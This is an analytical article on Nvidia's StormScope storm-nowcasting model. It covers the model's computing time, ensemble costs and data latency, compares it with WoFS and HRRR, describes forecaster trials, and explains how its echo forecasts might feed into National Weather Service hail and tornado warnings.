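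Nvidia advertises that the Colorado hail model based on StormScope produces forecasts "in minutes rather than hours". HRRR takes about an hour and WoFS takes less, so Nvidia is comparing the model with slower systems than those forecasters would otherwise use at this range.

### Running times

In their January paper, Pathak and colleagues reported that one forecast step takes 33 seconds on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres. A two-hour forecast has twelve ten-minute steps, so it takes 6.6 minutes to compute for one branch and about 13 minutes for the satellite and radar branches run one after the other. A second processor could cut the total to about 7 minutes (13 times 33 seconds). The satellite branch does not depend on the radar branch, so it could start on the image for 5:20 while the radar branch works on the map for 5:10.

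Nvidia's worked example ran more slowly. According to its published log, it took about 157 seconds to produce one satellite image and one radar map, more than twice the 66 seconds calculated from the January figure. At that speed, 12 steps would take about 31 minutes. The log does not include the processor's name.

| Version | Hardware | Reported time | Two-hour forecast in 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
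| January, paper | One H100 | 33 s per image, one branch | About 13 min |
| January, worked example | Not named | 157 s per satellite image and radar map | About 31 min |
| November, paper | Two B300s | About 5.5 min per forecast | About 5.5 min |

The November version does about five times as much arithmetic per network run, because its grid has four times as many cells and its attention windows contain more patches. Pathak and colleagues still made it faster by using two newer processors (B300s), 16-bit numbers and compiled code.

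StormScope takes minutes rather than seconds because it removes noise from each image in 100 steps. This requires 199 network runs per image, or 4,776 for a two-hour forecast. The November paper describes 100 steps as the setting for "maximum fidelity". With 20 steps, each image would need only 39 runs, but Pathak and colleagues published no scores for fewer steps. They also suggest distillation, which trains a network to do the work of many denoising steps in a few.

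The time a model takes to produce a forecast depends less on how many hours the forecast covers than on how many images the model generates. GenCast, Google DeepMind's global model, produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one of Google's chips, according to heise online. It moves ahead 12 hours at a time, so it reaches day 15 in 30 steps.

### What 16 members would need

The November paper does not state whether the 5.5 minutes cover one member or all 16. The size of the network helps to settle this. One network run takes about 40 trillion arithmetic operations, judging by the layer sizes, so a two-hour forecast with one member takes about

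4,776 × 4 · 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 · 10¹⁷ operations,

and 16 members take about 3 · 10¹⁸. A B300 can do at most about 2.5 · 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so two of them can do at most 1.7 · 10¹⁸ in 5.5 minutes. That is little more than half of what 16 members require, and real programs rarely come close to the maximum. Unless the team timed a version with fewer denoising steps, the figure must be for one member or at most a few.

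If the run time is for one member, an ensemble takes the times below. The last row is for an area the size of a WoFS domain, with the same margin of about 290 km as in the extrapolation test. This area covers 13 per cent of the national map.

| Forecast | On two B300s | On 32 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 member, 2 hours, whole country | 5.5 min | – |
| 16 members, 2 hours, whole country | 88 min | 5.5 min |
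| 16 members, 3 hours, whole country | 132 min | 8 min |
| 16 members, 2 hours, WoFS domain with margin | 12 min | Under 1 min |

On two processors, the national ensemble would be nearly useless because most of the two hours would pass before it finished. With 32 processors, each pair computes one member, so the ensemble takes no longer than a single forecast. The regional estimate assumes that computing time shrinks in proportion to area. Pathak and colleagues expect significant speedups on smaller domains but give no figures.

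Other machine-learned models need far less computation than StormScope. WoFSCast, which imitates WoFS, produces an 18-member, six-hour forecast in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. StormScope would need more than an hour of processor time for the same area and range. Unlike StormScope, however, WoFSCast has to wait for WoFS's data assimilation to supply its starting state.

### From observation to forecast

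Forecasters have to wait for satellite data before the computation can begin. The files in Nvidia's worked example show how long the data take to arrive for a forecast that nominally starts at 12:00. The last three rows of the timetable add the running time, based on the speed of the November version on two B300s.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:39 | Time stamp of the radar map |
| 12:01:17 to 12:03:55 | The satellite scans the United States |
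| 12:04:06 | The satellite data file is created |
| About 12:04:40 | The program has fetched the data and fitted them to the model's grid |
| About 12:05 | Forecast for 12:10 |
| About 12:07 | Forecast for 13:00 |
| About 12:10 | Forecast for 14:00 |

Ten minutes is a minimum, because the example used archived data from 2023 and so leaves out the time a new file takes to reach users. But the maps come out one at a time, so a forecaster could look at the first hour while the processors work on the second.

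The timetable also shows that the lead times are slightly inaccurate. The satellite image for 12:00 can show clouds as late as 12:04, so the satellite part of a ten-minute forecast may extend only six minutes ahead.

WoFS takes more than 15 minutes to assimilate data and produce a forecast, according to Pathak and colleagues. HRRR's forecasts take about an hour to arrive, according to Agrawal and colleagues, and nearly all of that time passes before the model's starting state is ready.

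How often a system starts a new forecast matters as well. If each forecast arrives d minutes after its start time and a new one starts every Δ minutes, the newest available forecast is on average

d + Δ/2

minutes old. It is d minutes old when it arrives, and d + Δ just before the next one replaces it.

| System | New forecast every | Delay after start time | Average age of the newest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
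| StormScope, November version | 10 min | At least 10 min | At least 15 min |
| WoFS | 30 min | More than 15 min | More than 30 min |
| HRRR | 60 min | About 60 min | About 90 min |

The figures in the table for StormScope hold if StormScope starts a new forecast each time new images arrive, every ten minutes, and has enough processors to do so. On these figures, its newest forecast is about 15 minutes fresher than WoFS's, and about 10 of those minutes come from starting more often rather than finishing sooner.

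Extrapolation is faster than all of these. Moving a map takes perhaps ten operations per cell, so 12 maps on the 3 km grid take about 200 million operations, roughly a billionth of what one StormScope member takes. Estimating the motion adds to this, as do the layers and noise of pySTEPS, but ordinary processors can handle it all. Extrapolation also needs no satellite image and can restart with each new radar map, every two minutes. For the first few minutes of a storm's movement, a fresh extrapolation may therefore compete with a StormScope forecast that is 15 minutes old. The November test did not measure this because it started all methods at the same time.

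### The European version and its data pipeline

The satellite model that Nvidia published for the Meteosat region in July has run on live data. *NVIDIA: Building a Low-Latency Earth-2 Nowcasting Pipeline with Earthmover*, a joint post of 21 October 2026 by Nvidia and the data company Earthmover, describes a demonstration for an Nvidia conference in Berlin. The demonstration turned new Meteosat images into cloud forecasts for the next two hours, in ten-minute steps.

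According to the post, faster computation solves only one part of the problem. An ordinary forecasting system downloads observations, decodes them, fits them to the model's grid, runs the model, copies the results to shared storage, and converts them into a format users can open. Each stage usually starts only after the previous one finishes.

The amounts of data are large enough for this to matter. The European grid described by Nvidia has 1,120 by 2,432 points and 16 satellite channels. A two-hour forecast with 12 images therefore contains

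1,120 × 2,432 × 16 × 12 ≈ 523 million values,

or about 2.1 GB at four bytes each. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, sending one member takes about 17 seconds and sending 16 members takes four and a half minutes, nearly as long as StormScope's two-hour computation for the United States.

Nvidia and Earthmover shortened the wait in several ways. The program fetches only the parts of the satellite files that the model needs. While the graphics processor works on one image, the program writes the previous one to cloud storage. If each image takes 20 seconds to compute and 5 to write, overlapping the two steps cuts the time for 12 images from 300 seconds to 245. Users can read map tiles from the stored forecast, or query it like a database, without waiting for anyone to convert the files.

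The other Meteosat version, which also covers the Middle East and Africa, has seven times as many grid points as the European one. It should take much longer to run despite having fewer parameters (176 million against 306 million), because the network has to process every patch of the larger map. The European version probably has more parameters because it stores a list of numbers for each place on its map.

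Better instruments can also reduce the delay. Both versions use images taken ten minutes apart, so a cloud that starts to grow just after one scan may not appear in the images for up to ten minutes. ESA's *MTG-I2 weather satellite delivers first images* showed, with pictures from November 2026, that a second Meteosat imager can scan Europe every 2.5 minutes. StormScope could in principle start a new forecast after each of these scans, still using input images ten minutes apart, if it works with data from a different satellite.

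### Processor time and training cost

Thirty-two processors produce the national ensemble in one-sixteenth of the time that two take, but the total computation is the same, about 176 processor-minutes. Issuing such an ensemble every ten minutes would keep about 18 B300 processors busy continuously.

WoFS needs many more processors than StormScope, though much cheaper ones. It takes ten minutes on about 1,100 conventional processors to produce a six-hour forecast with 18 members, or about 100 processor-minutes for each hour of one member's forecast. StormScope would need about 0.7 minutes on a B300 for each of those hours, covering the same area plus its margin. StormScope is cheaper to run if a B300 costs less than about 140 conventional processors for the same length of time. These figures leave out WoFS's data assimilation, which would add to its cost, and don't adjust for the difference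 in output. WoFS computes a three-dimensional atmosphere, while the November version of StormScope forecasts 11 flat maps.

Pathak and colleagues call StormScope's gain in efficiency "enormous", but they don't compare its processor time or cost with those of WoFS. The claim is reasonable for the number of processors and less certain for cost. It is too strong for the wait for a forecast, which is perhaps a third shorter than with WoFS, including the time for the satellite scan.

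Even the smaller January version needs fairly expensive hardware. Nvidia's documentation lists 80 GB of memory for the satellite branch, which is as much as an H100 has and far more than most desktop computers have.

The November paper reports that each of the six expert networks was trained on 32 H100s, but not how long the training took. The amount of data allows a rough estimate. In each branch, the experts together made 35 passes through the archive, for a total of about 18 million training examples across both branches. Training on an example takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network once. If the H100s reached between 10 and 40 per cent of their top speed with 16-bit numbers, the training took between 1,500 and 6,000 processor-hours, or two to eight days on 32 processors. This excludes trial runs and discarded designs. For comparison, Nvidia puts the training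 of CorrDiff over the contiguous United States at less than 1,000 processor-hours.

At the November speed, the 929 test forecasts, with 16 members each, would have taken about 4,000 processor-hours on B300s. Running a national ensemble every ten minutes would take about 420 processor-hours a day, and after about two weeks the total would exceed even the higher estimate for training.

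## Trials by forecasters and use for warnings

American forecasters tested StormScope in an experimental trial in the spring of 2026 and rated its forecasts highly. No public warnings depended on the trial. Warnings also require information about hail, wind and rotation that StormScope does not forecast. For now, its most plausible use is to show forecasters early which storms to watch.

### Who issues a warning, and on what evidence

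The National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center in Norman, Oklahoma, issues watches, which mean that conditions over a large area favour dangerous storms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), a tornado watch typically lasts six to eight hours, and the centre aims to issue it at least two hours before the first tornado. The agency's 122 local offices issue warnings, which tell people in a storm's path to take shelter.

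A local forecaster issues a tornado warning when someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. The usual sign on radar is a small area where strong winds blowing towards the radar are right beside strong winds blowing away from it, which means the storm is rotating. For a severe thunderstorm warning, the forecaster must expect hail at least 1 inch (2.5 cm) across or gusts of at least 58 miles (93 km) an hour. Even frequent lightning does not justify one on its own.

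The forecaster then outlines the area the storm will probably cross. The warning describes the hazard, the places and times at risk, and what people should do. People receive it through mobile phones, television, radio and sirens. The Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings and 23,434 severe thunderstorm warnings in 2025, according to Graham's (2026) presentation to emergency managers. That is about 72 warnings a day.

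### Lead times and false alarms

The Weather Service judges its tornado warnings by three measures. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) checked them for the Commerce Department's inspector general in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*.

| Measure | Meaning | Current goal | Record since fiscal year 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | Average share of a tornado's track that lay inside a warning | At least 72% | Consistently missed |
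| Lead time | Average time between the warning and the tornado | At least 13 minutes | Consistently missed |
| False alarm ratio | Share of warnings without a tornado | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |

At a false alarm ratio of 71 per cent, about 2,140 of the 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025 would have been false alarms.

The official lead time of a tornado warning is longer than most people would expect. The Weather Service calculates it for every minute that the tornado is on the ground and then takes the average. On 13 December 2022, for example, a tornado near Dallas lasted 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. People at the point of touchdown had no warning, but the points that the tornado reached in minutes 8 to 16 had lead times of one to nine minutes, which add up to 45. Dividing this total by the 17 points from minute 0 to minute 16 gives an official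 lead time of 2.65 minutes.

Bewley and colleagues found that this method lengthens the average lead time by 0.85 minutes, or 12 per cent, compared with counting only up to touchdown. From these two figures, the average since 2017 works out to about eight minutes by the official method and about seven minutes before touchdown. Tornadoes rated EF-3 or higher get earlier warnings, and the Weather Service has met the 13-minute goal for them since 2008, but they are only about 3 per cent of the total.

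Older figures look better at least partly because National Weather Service offices then warned whole counties and calculated the scores differently. The agency's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) gives a lead time of 13 minutes for each year from 2003 to 2005, with false alarm ratios of 74 to 77 per cent.

There was also a real decline in tornado warning performance after 2011. Bewley and colleagues cite research suggesting that after that spring's tornadoes, forecasters became more reluctant to issue warnings because they wanted to reduce false alarms. The false alarm ratio improved slightly, but more tornadoes struck without a warning and lead times became shorter. With the same information, forecasters can improve one of these measures only by worsening another. To improve all three, they need better information about which storms will become dangerous.

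### Warning on a forecast

Forecasters who wait for rotation or a sighting before warning of a tornado can give no more notice than the time between that sign and the damage. Under warn-on-forecast, the idea behind WoFS, they would warn when a model predicts that a storm will become dangerous, perhaps before it has formed. In 2017, Congress asked NOAA to work towards predicting tornadoes more than an hour ahead.

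Progress has been slow. NOAA's plan listed ten activities for the first five years, and Bewley and colleagues found that six were still incomplete in August 2024. The plan had no dedicated funding. NOAA replied that the transfer of WoFS to the Weather Service was a step towards the goal. The Congressional Research Service still described warn-on-forecast as experimental in November 2025, when a Senate bill proposed requiring a plan for its use.

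A warning with a longer lead time also has to cover more ground. Suppose a storm is 10 km wide and moves at 60 km an hour. A 20-minute warning with a margin of 3 km on each side covers 20 by 16 km, or 320 km². A one-hour warning might need a margin of 10 km, because the storm's position is less certain by then. It would cover 60 by 30 km, or 1,800 km², more than five times as much, and the storm would miss most people in that area. NOAA hopes to reduce this problem with Threats-in-Motion, a system in which the warned area moves with the storm.

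Forecasters use WoFS mainly in the hours between a watch and a warning. *Collaborative Exploration of Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance for NWS Forecast Operations* describes an online experiment in which 16 Weather Service forecasters used WoFS in simulated tasks from this period. In a real case, the Paducah office sent an early alert to emergency officials, not the public, before the Carter County tornado of March 2025. StormScope could support alerts like this without meeting the standard of evidence for a warning.

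### The Spring Forecasting Experiment of 2026

The Storm Prediction Center and NSSL hold the Spring Forecasting Experiment every year in Norman. Participants use new tools to make experimental forecasts, and the next day they compare the models' forecasts with what happened. In 2026 the experiment lasted five weeks and included StormScope.

Pathak and colleagues report that operational meteorologists gave StormScope a median quality score of 8 out of 10 across 111 evaluations. The forecasters also clearly preferred StormScope to WoFSCast, the network that imitates WoFS. Pathak and colleagues plot both models' scores but give a median only for StormScope. They quote no comments from the forecasters and do not say whether the trial used the same version of StormScope as their test against WoFS.

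The 111 evaluations cover far fewer than 111 separate weather situations. Clark and colleagues report that participants evaluated models on four mornings a week in 2025. Over five weeks, that schedule would give 20 mornings, with five or six scores for each. A few days with storms that suited StormScope could therefore have noticeably shifted the median.

Forecasters' ratings can capture qualities that the usual scores miss, such as whether a line of storms keeps its shape. But forecasters may also rate a forecast highly because it looks realistic. StormScope learned to generate maps that look like real radar, which gives it an advantage with people who look at radar every day. The comparison with NowcastNet showed that the model with the better-looking maps does not always have the higher CSI. A high rating is good evidence that forecasters find the maps believable, but weaker evidence that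 the storms are in the right places.

The trial did not compare StormScope directly with WoFS. Pathak and colleagues use WoFSCast as a substitute because it closely matches WoFS in scores and forecasters' judgements, so forecasters would probably have preferred StormScope's radar maps to those of WoFS too, at least in the first two hours. This comparison does not cover the other information WoFS provides, including the wind and rotation inside each storm, so a forecaster who preferred StormScope's maps could still choose WoFS if only one were available.

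The ratings also come from an experiment with links to StormScope's developers. Adam Clark of NSSL was first author of the 2025 experiment's plan and co-wrote the November paper on StormScope. The programme for NOAA's August 2026 workshop lists a talk by Clark on the 2026 experiment's AI results. However, Corey Potvin, another co-author of the StormScope paper, helped develop WoFSCast and had no obvious reason to want it rated lower.

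Using a forecast on duty is harder than scoring it the next morning, because forecasters must watch several storms at once without knowing the outcome. No published study appears to have tested whether StormScope leads forecasters to issue earlier or more accurate warnings. Simulated tasks like those in the WoFS experiment could test this.

### The hail version from Colorado

Colorado State University has trained its own version of StormScope for northern Colorado and southern Wyoming, where hail often damages crops, houses and solar farms. The model is named Hail-StormScope, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Colorado State University and Nvidia partner to extend severe storm prediction lead times*. The team, led by the radar engineer V. Chandrasekar, trained it on high-resolution maps that combine data from several radars, and began using it within a few months. It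 can also use data from the university's own research radar.

According to an Nvidia case study, Hail-StormScope gives skilful ensemble forecasts of severe hailstorms two to three hours ahead, whereas earlier methods were effective for 30 to 60 minutes. Chandrasekar's team had previously relied on extrapolating the movement of existing storms, so the comparison is with extrapolation, not WoFS.

The case study gives no scores or number of storms tested, and it does not define "skillful". The claim is strong, because the national version of StormScope had little skill left for 55 dBZ echoes after two hours. A regional model with finer radar data might do better, but showing that would require published results. Neither account mentions a forecast of hail size. Both describe training on radar data, so Hail-StormScope may forecast the strong echoes that usually accompany hail and leave the forecaster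 to judge hailstone size.

### Who uses Earth-2 Nowcasting

At the launch in January, Nvidia named five organisations that were using, testing or planning to use the model.

| Status in January 2026 | Organisation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Using | Southwest Power Pool, with Hitachi | Wind forecasts for the same day and the next |
| Planning to use | Israel Meteorological Service | High-resolution forecasts up to eight times a day |
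| Evaluating | The Weather Company | Local forecasts of severe weather |
| Evaluating | TotalEnergies | Short-term risks to energy systems |
| Evaluating | National Weather Service | Improvements to its forecasting work |

Southwest Power Pool, which manages the electricity grid in a large part of the central United States, was the only organisation already using Earth-2 Nowcasting. It combines the model with FourCastNet3, Nvidia's global model. StormScope does not forecast wind, and Nvidia gives the range of Earth-2 Nowcasting as zero to six hours, so the grid operator's next-day wind forecasts presumably come from FourCastNet3. StormScope could still show when a line of storms will reach a wind farm, where a sudden outflow of cold air can change the output within minutes.

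The Israel Meteorological Service already used CorrDiff but could not have run the January version of StormScope for Israel, which lies outside that version's map. The later Meteosat version covers the Middle East, but only with satellite images. Nvidia's statement about the National Weather Service is less specific than the others, referring to "the new models" without naming Earth-2 Nowcasting.

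None of the five appears to have announced a change of status by early December. The spring experiment is the clearest sign of progress at the Weather Service, since the Storm Prediction Center is part of that agency. Tom Hamill and Montgomery Flora of The Weather Company commented on early drafts of the November paper. This shows continuing contact, but it does not show that the company uses the model.

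### What a forecast of echoes leaves out

Warnings concern what reaches the ground, but StormScope forecasts only the strength of the radar echo. Hailstones of very different sizes can produce the same echo. If echo strength increases with the sixth power of diameter, which is only approximately true for hail, one 3 cm hailstone that would justify a severe thunderstorm warning produces the same echo as 729 stones of 1 cm that would not.

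Wind is even harder to infer. The strongest gusts often arrive ahead of the rain. In dry regions, a storm with a weak radar echo can produce severe gusts because evaporating rain cools the air and makes it sink faster. Forecasters look for rotation when assessing the risk of a tornado. StormScope lacks Doppler velocities, so it can show a storm that might produce a tornado but not whether the storm is rotating.

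WoFS simulates wind and rotation, for which StormScope has no comparable output. Clark and colleagues planned to compare 15-minute WoFS forecasts of low-level wind, updraft speed and updraft rotation with MRMS data to find out whether they could stand in for observed hazards.

Pathak and colleagues list the missing hazards as a limitation and suggest that the model also forecast hail size and wind gusts. Hail would probably be easier to add, because MRMS already includes an estimate of maximum hail size. The radar branch could learn to forecast that estimate in the same way as reflectivity, but it would also learn any errors in it. No comparable map exists for gusts, because weather stations are too far apart to record most of them.

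Forecasters would also have to allow for StormScope's overconfidence in the third hour. If 15 of 16 members show a storm over a town two and a half hours ahead, the real chance may be well below the implied 94 per cent.

Uneven radar coverage is a separate problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Weather Radar* (2026) lists coverage gaps, interference and the age of the radars among the main concerns about the national network. StormScope receives a coverage map as input, but this does not fill the gaps. It learned to predict what MRMS shows, so where the radar beam passes above shallow rain, even a forecast that matched MRMS perfectly would miss that rain. Tests against MRMS cannot reveal the omission, because MRMS has the same gap. The problem is smaller for tall hailstorms, because their cores extend high enough for a distant radar to detect them.

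Finally, the forecasts have to be available in the software that forecasters use to prepare warnings. The Weather Service's current system, AWIPS, is due for replacement. Jordan (2026) testified to the House of Representatives that the agency had recently awarded contracts for a cloud-based successor. New models might be easier to add to such a system, but the testimony does not mention StormScope.

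### Six members out of 16

Suppose that at 5:30 p.m. a storm is 60 km west of a town and moving towards it at 60 km an hour. StormScope produces 16 members from the 5:30 images, and a forecaster looks at their maps for 6:30. Six of the maps show an echo of at least 55 dBZ within a 33 km square around the town.

If six of the 16 ensemble members predict an event, the simplest estimate of its chance is 37.5 per cent, but 16 members are a small sample. If the true chance were 25 per cent, six or more members of a perfect ensemble would still predict the event about 19 per cent of the time. If it were 50 per cent, six or fewer would do so about 23 per cent of the time. A forecaster should therefore read the result as a chance of perhaps a quarter to a half.

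The published reliability diagrams do not show how far to trust this figure, because they measure the share of the square that strong echoes cover. If the core fills 12 of the square's 121 cells in each of the six members, the value in the diagram is

(6/16) · (12/121) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 per cent. To check the 37.5 per cent, somebody would have to collect past forecasts in which six of 16 members showed a core near a given place, and count how often one occurred. If it happened in 50 of 200 cases, the forecaster should use 25 per cent.

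If most of the other ten members show a 50 dBZ storm over the town, the storm's arrival is fairly certain and only its strength is in doubt. If they show a 55 dBZ core 30 km to the north, a dangerous storm is likely but its path is uncertain, and the next district needs the same attention. If they show no storm, the forecaster should look for the reason, perhaps by checking whether the storm on the current radar map is growing or weakening.

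The next step is from echo to hazard. If half of such cores produce hail of warning size near the town, the chance of severe hail is about 0.375 × 0.5, or 19 per cent, leaving aside hail from weaker echoes. This is probably too low to tell a whole town to take shelter an hour ahead, but it can justify cheaper precautions. A precaution pays off on average when

p > C / L,

where p is the chance of the event, C the cost of the precaution and L the loss that it prevents. A car dealer who can spend $1,000 on moving cars under a roof to prevent $50,000 of damage should do so at any chance above 2 per cent. Cancelling an outdoor concert might cost 40 per cent of the loss it could prevent, so the organiser should wait for the next forecast.

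With enough processors, the model could produce a new forecast every ten minutes, and each forecast would be ready about ten minutes after the images it starts from.

| Forecast arrives | Storm's distance from town | Members with a 55 dBZ core | Radar and spotters | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:40 | 50 km | 6 of 16 | Echo of 50 dBZ, no reports of hail | Tell emergency managers that hail is possible around 6:30 |
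| 6:00 | 30 km | 10 of 16 | Echo of 60 dBZ high in the storm | Issue a severe thunderstorm warning for the area just ahead of the storm |
| 6:10 | 20 km | 13 of 16 | Spotter reports 3 cm hail | Extend the warning to the town |

The town gets its warning 20 minutes before the storm arrives, based on radar and a spotter's report, as it would today. StormScope adds a call to emergency managers half an hour before the warning. If the storm had weakened after 5:40 and the count had fallen to two members, that call would have done very little harm, but a public warning issued at the same time would have been another false alarm.
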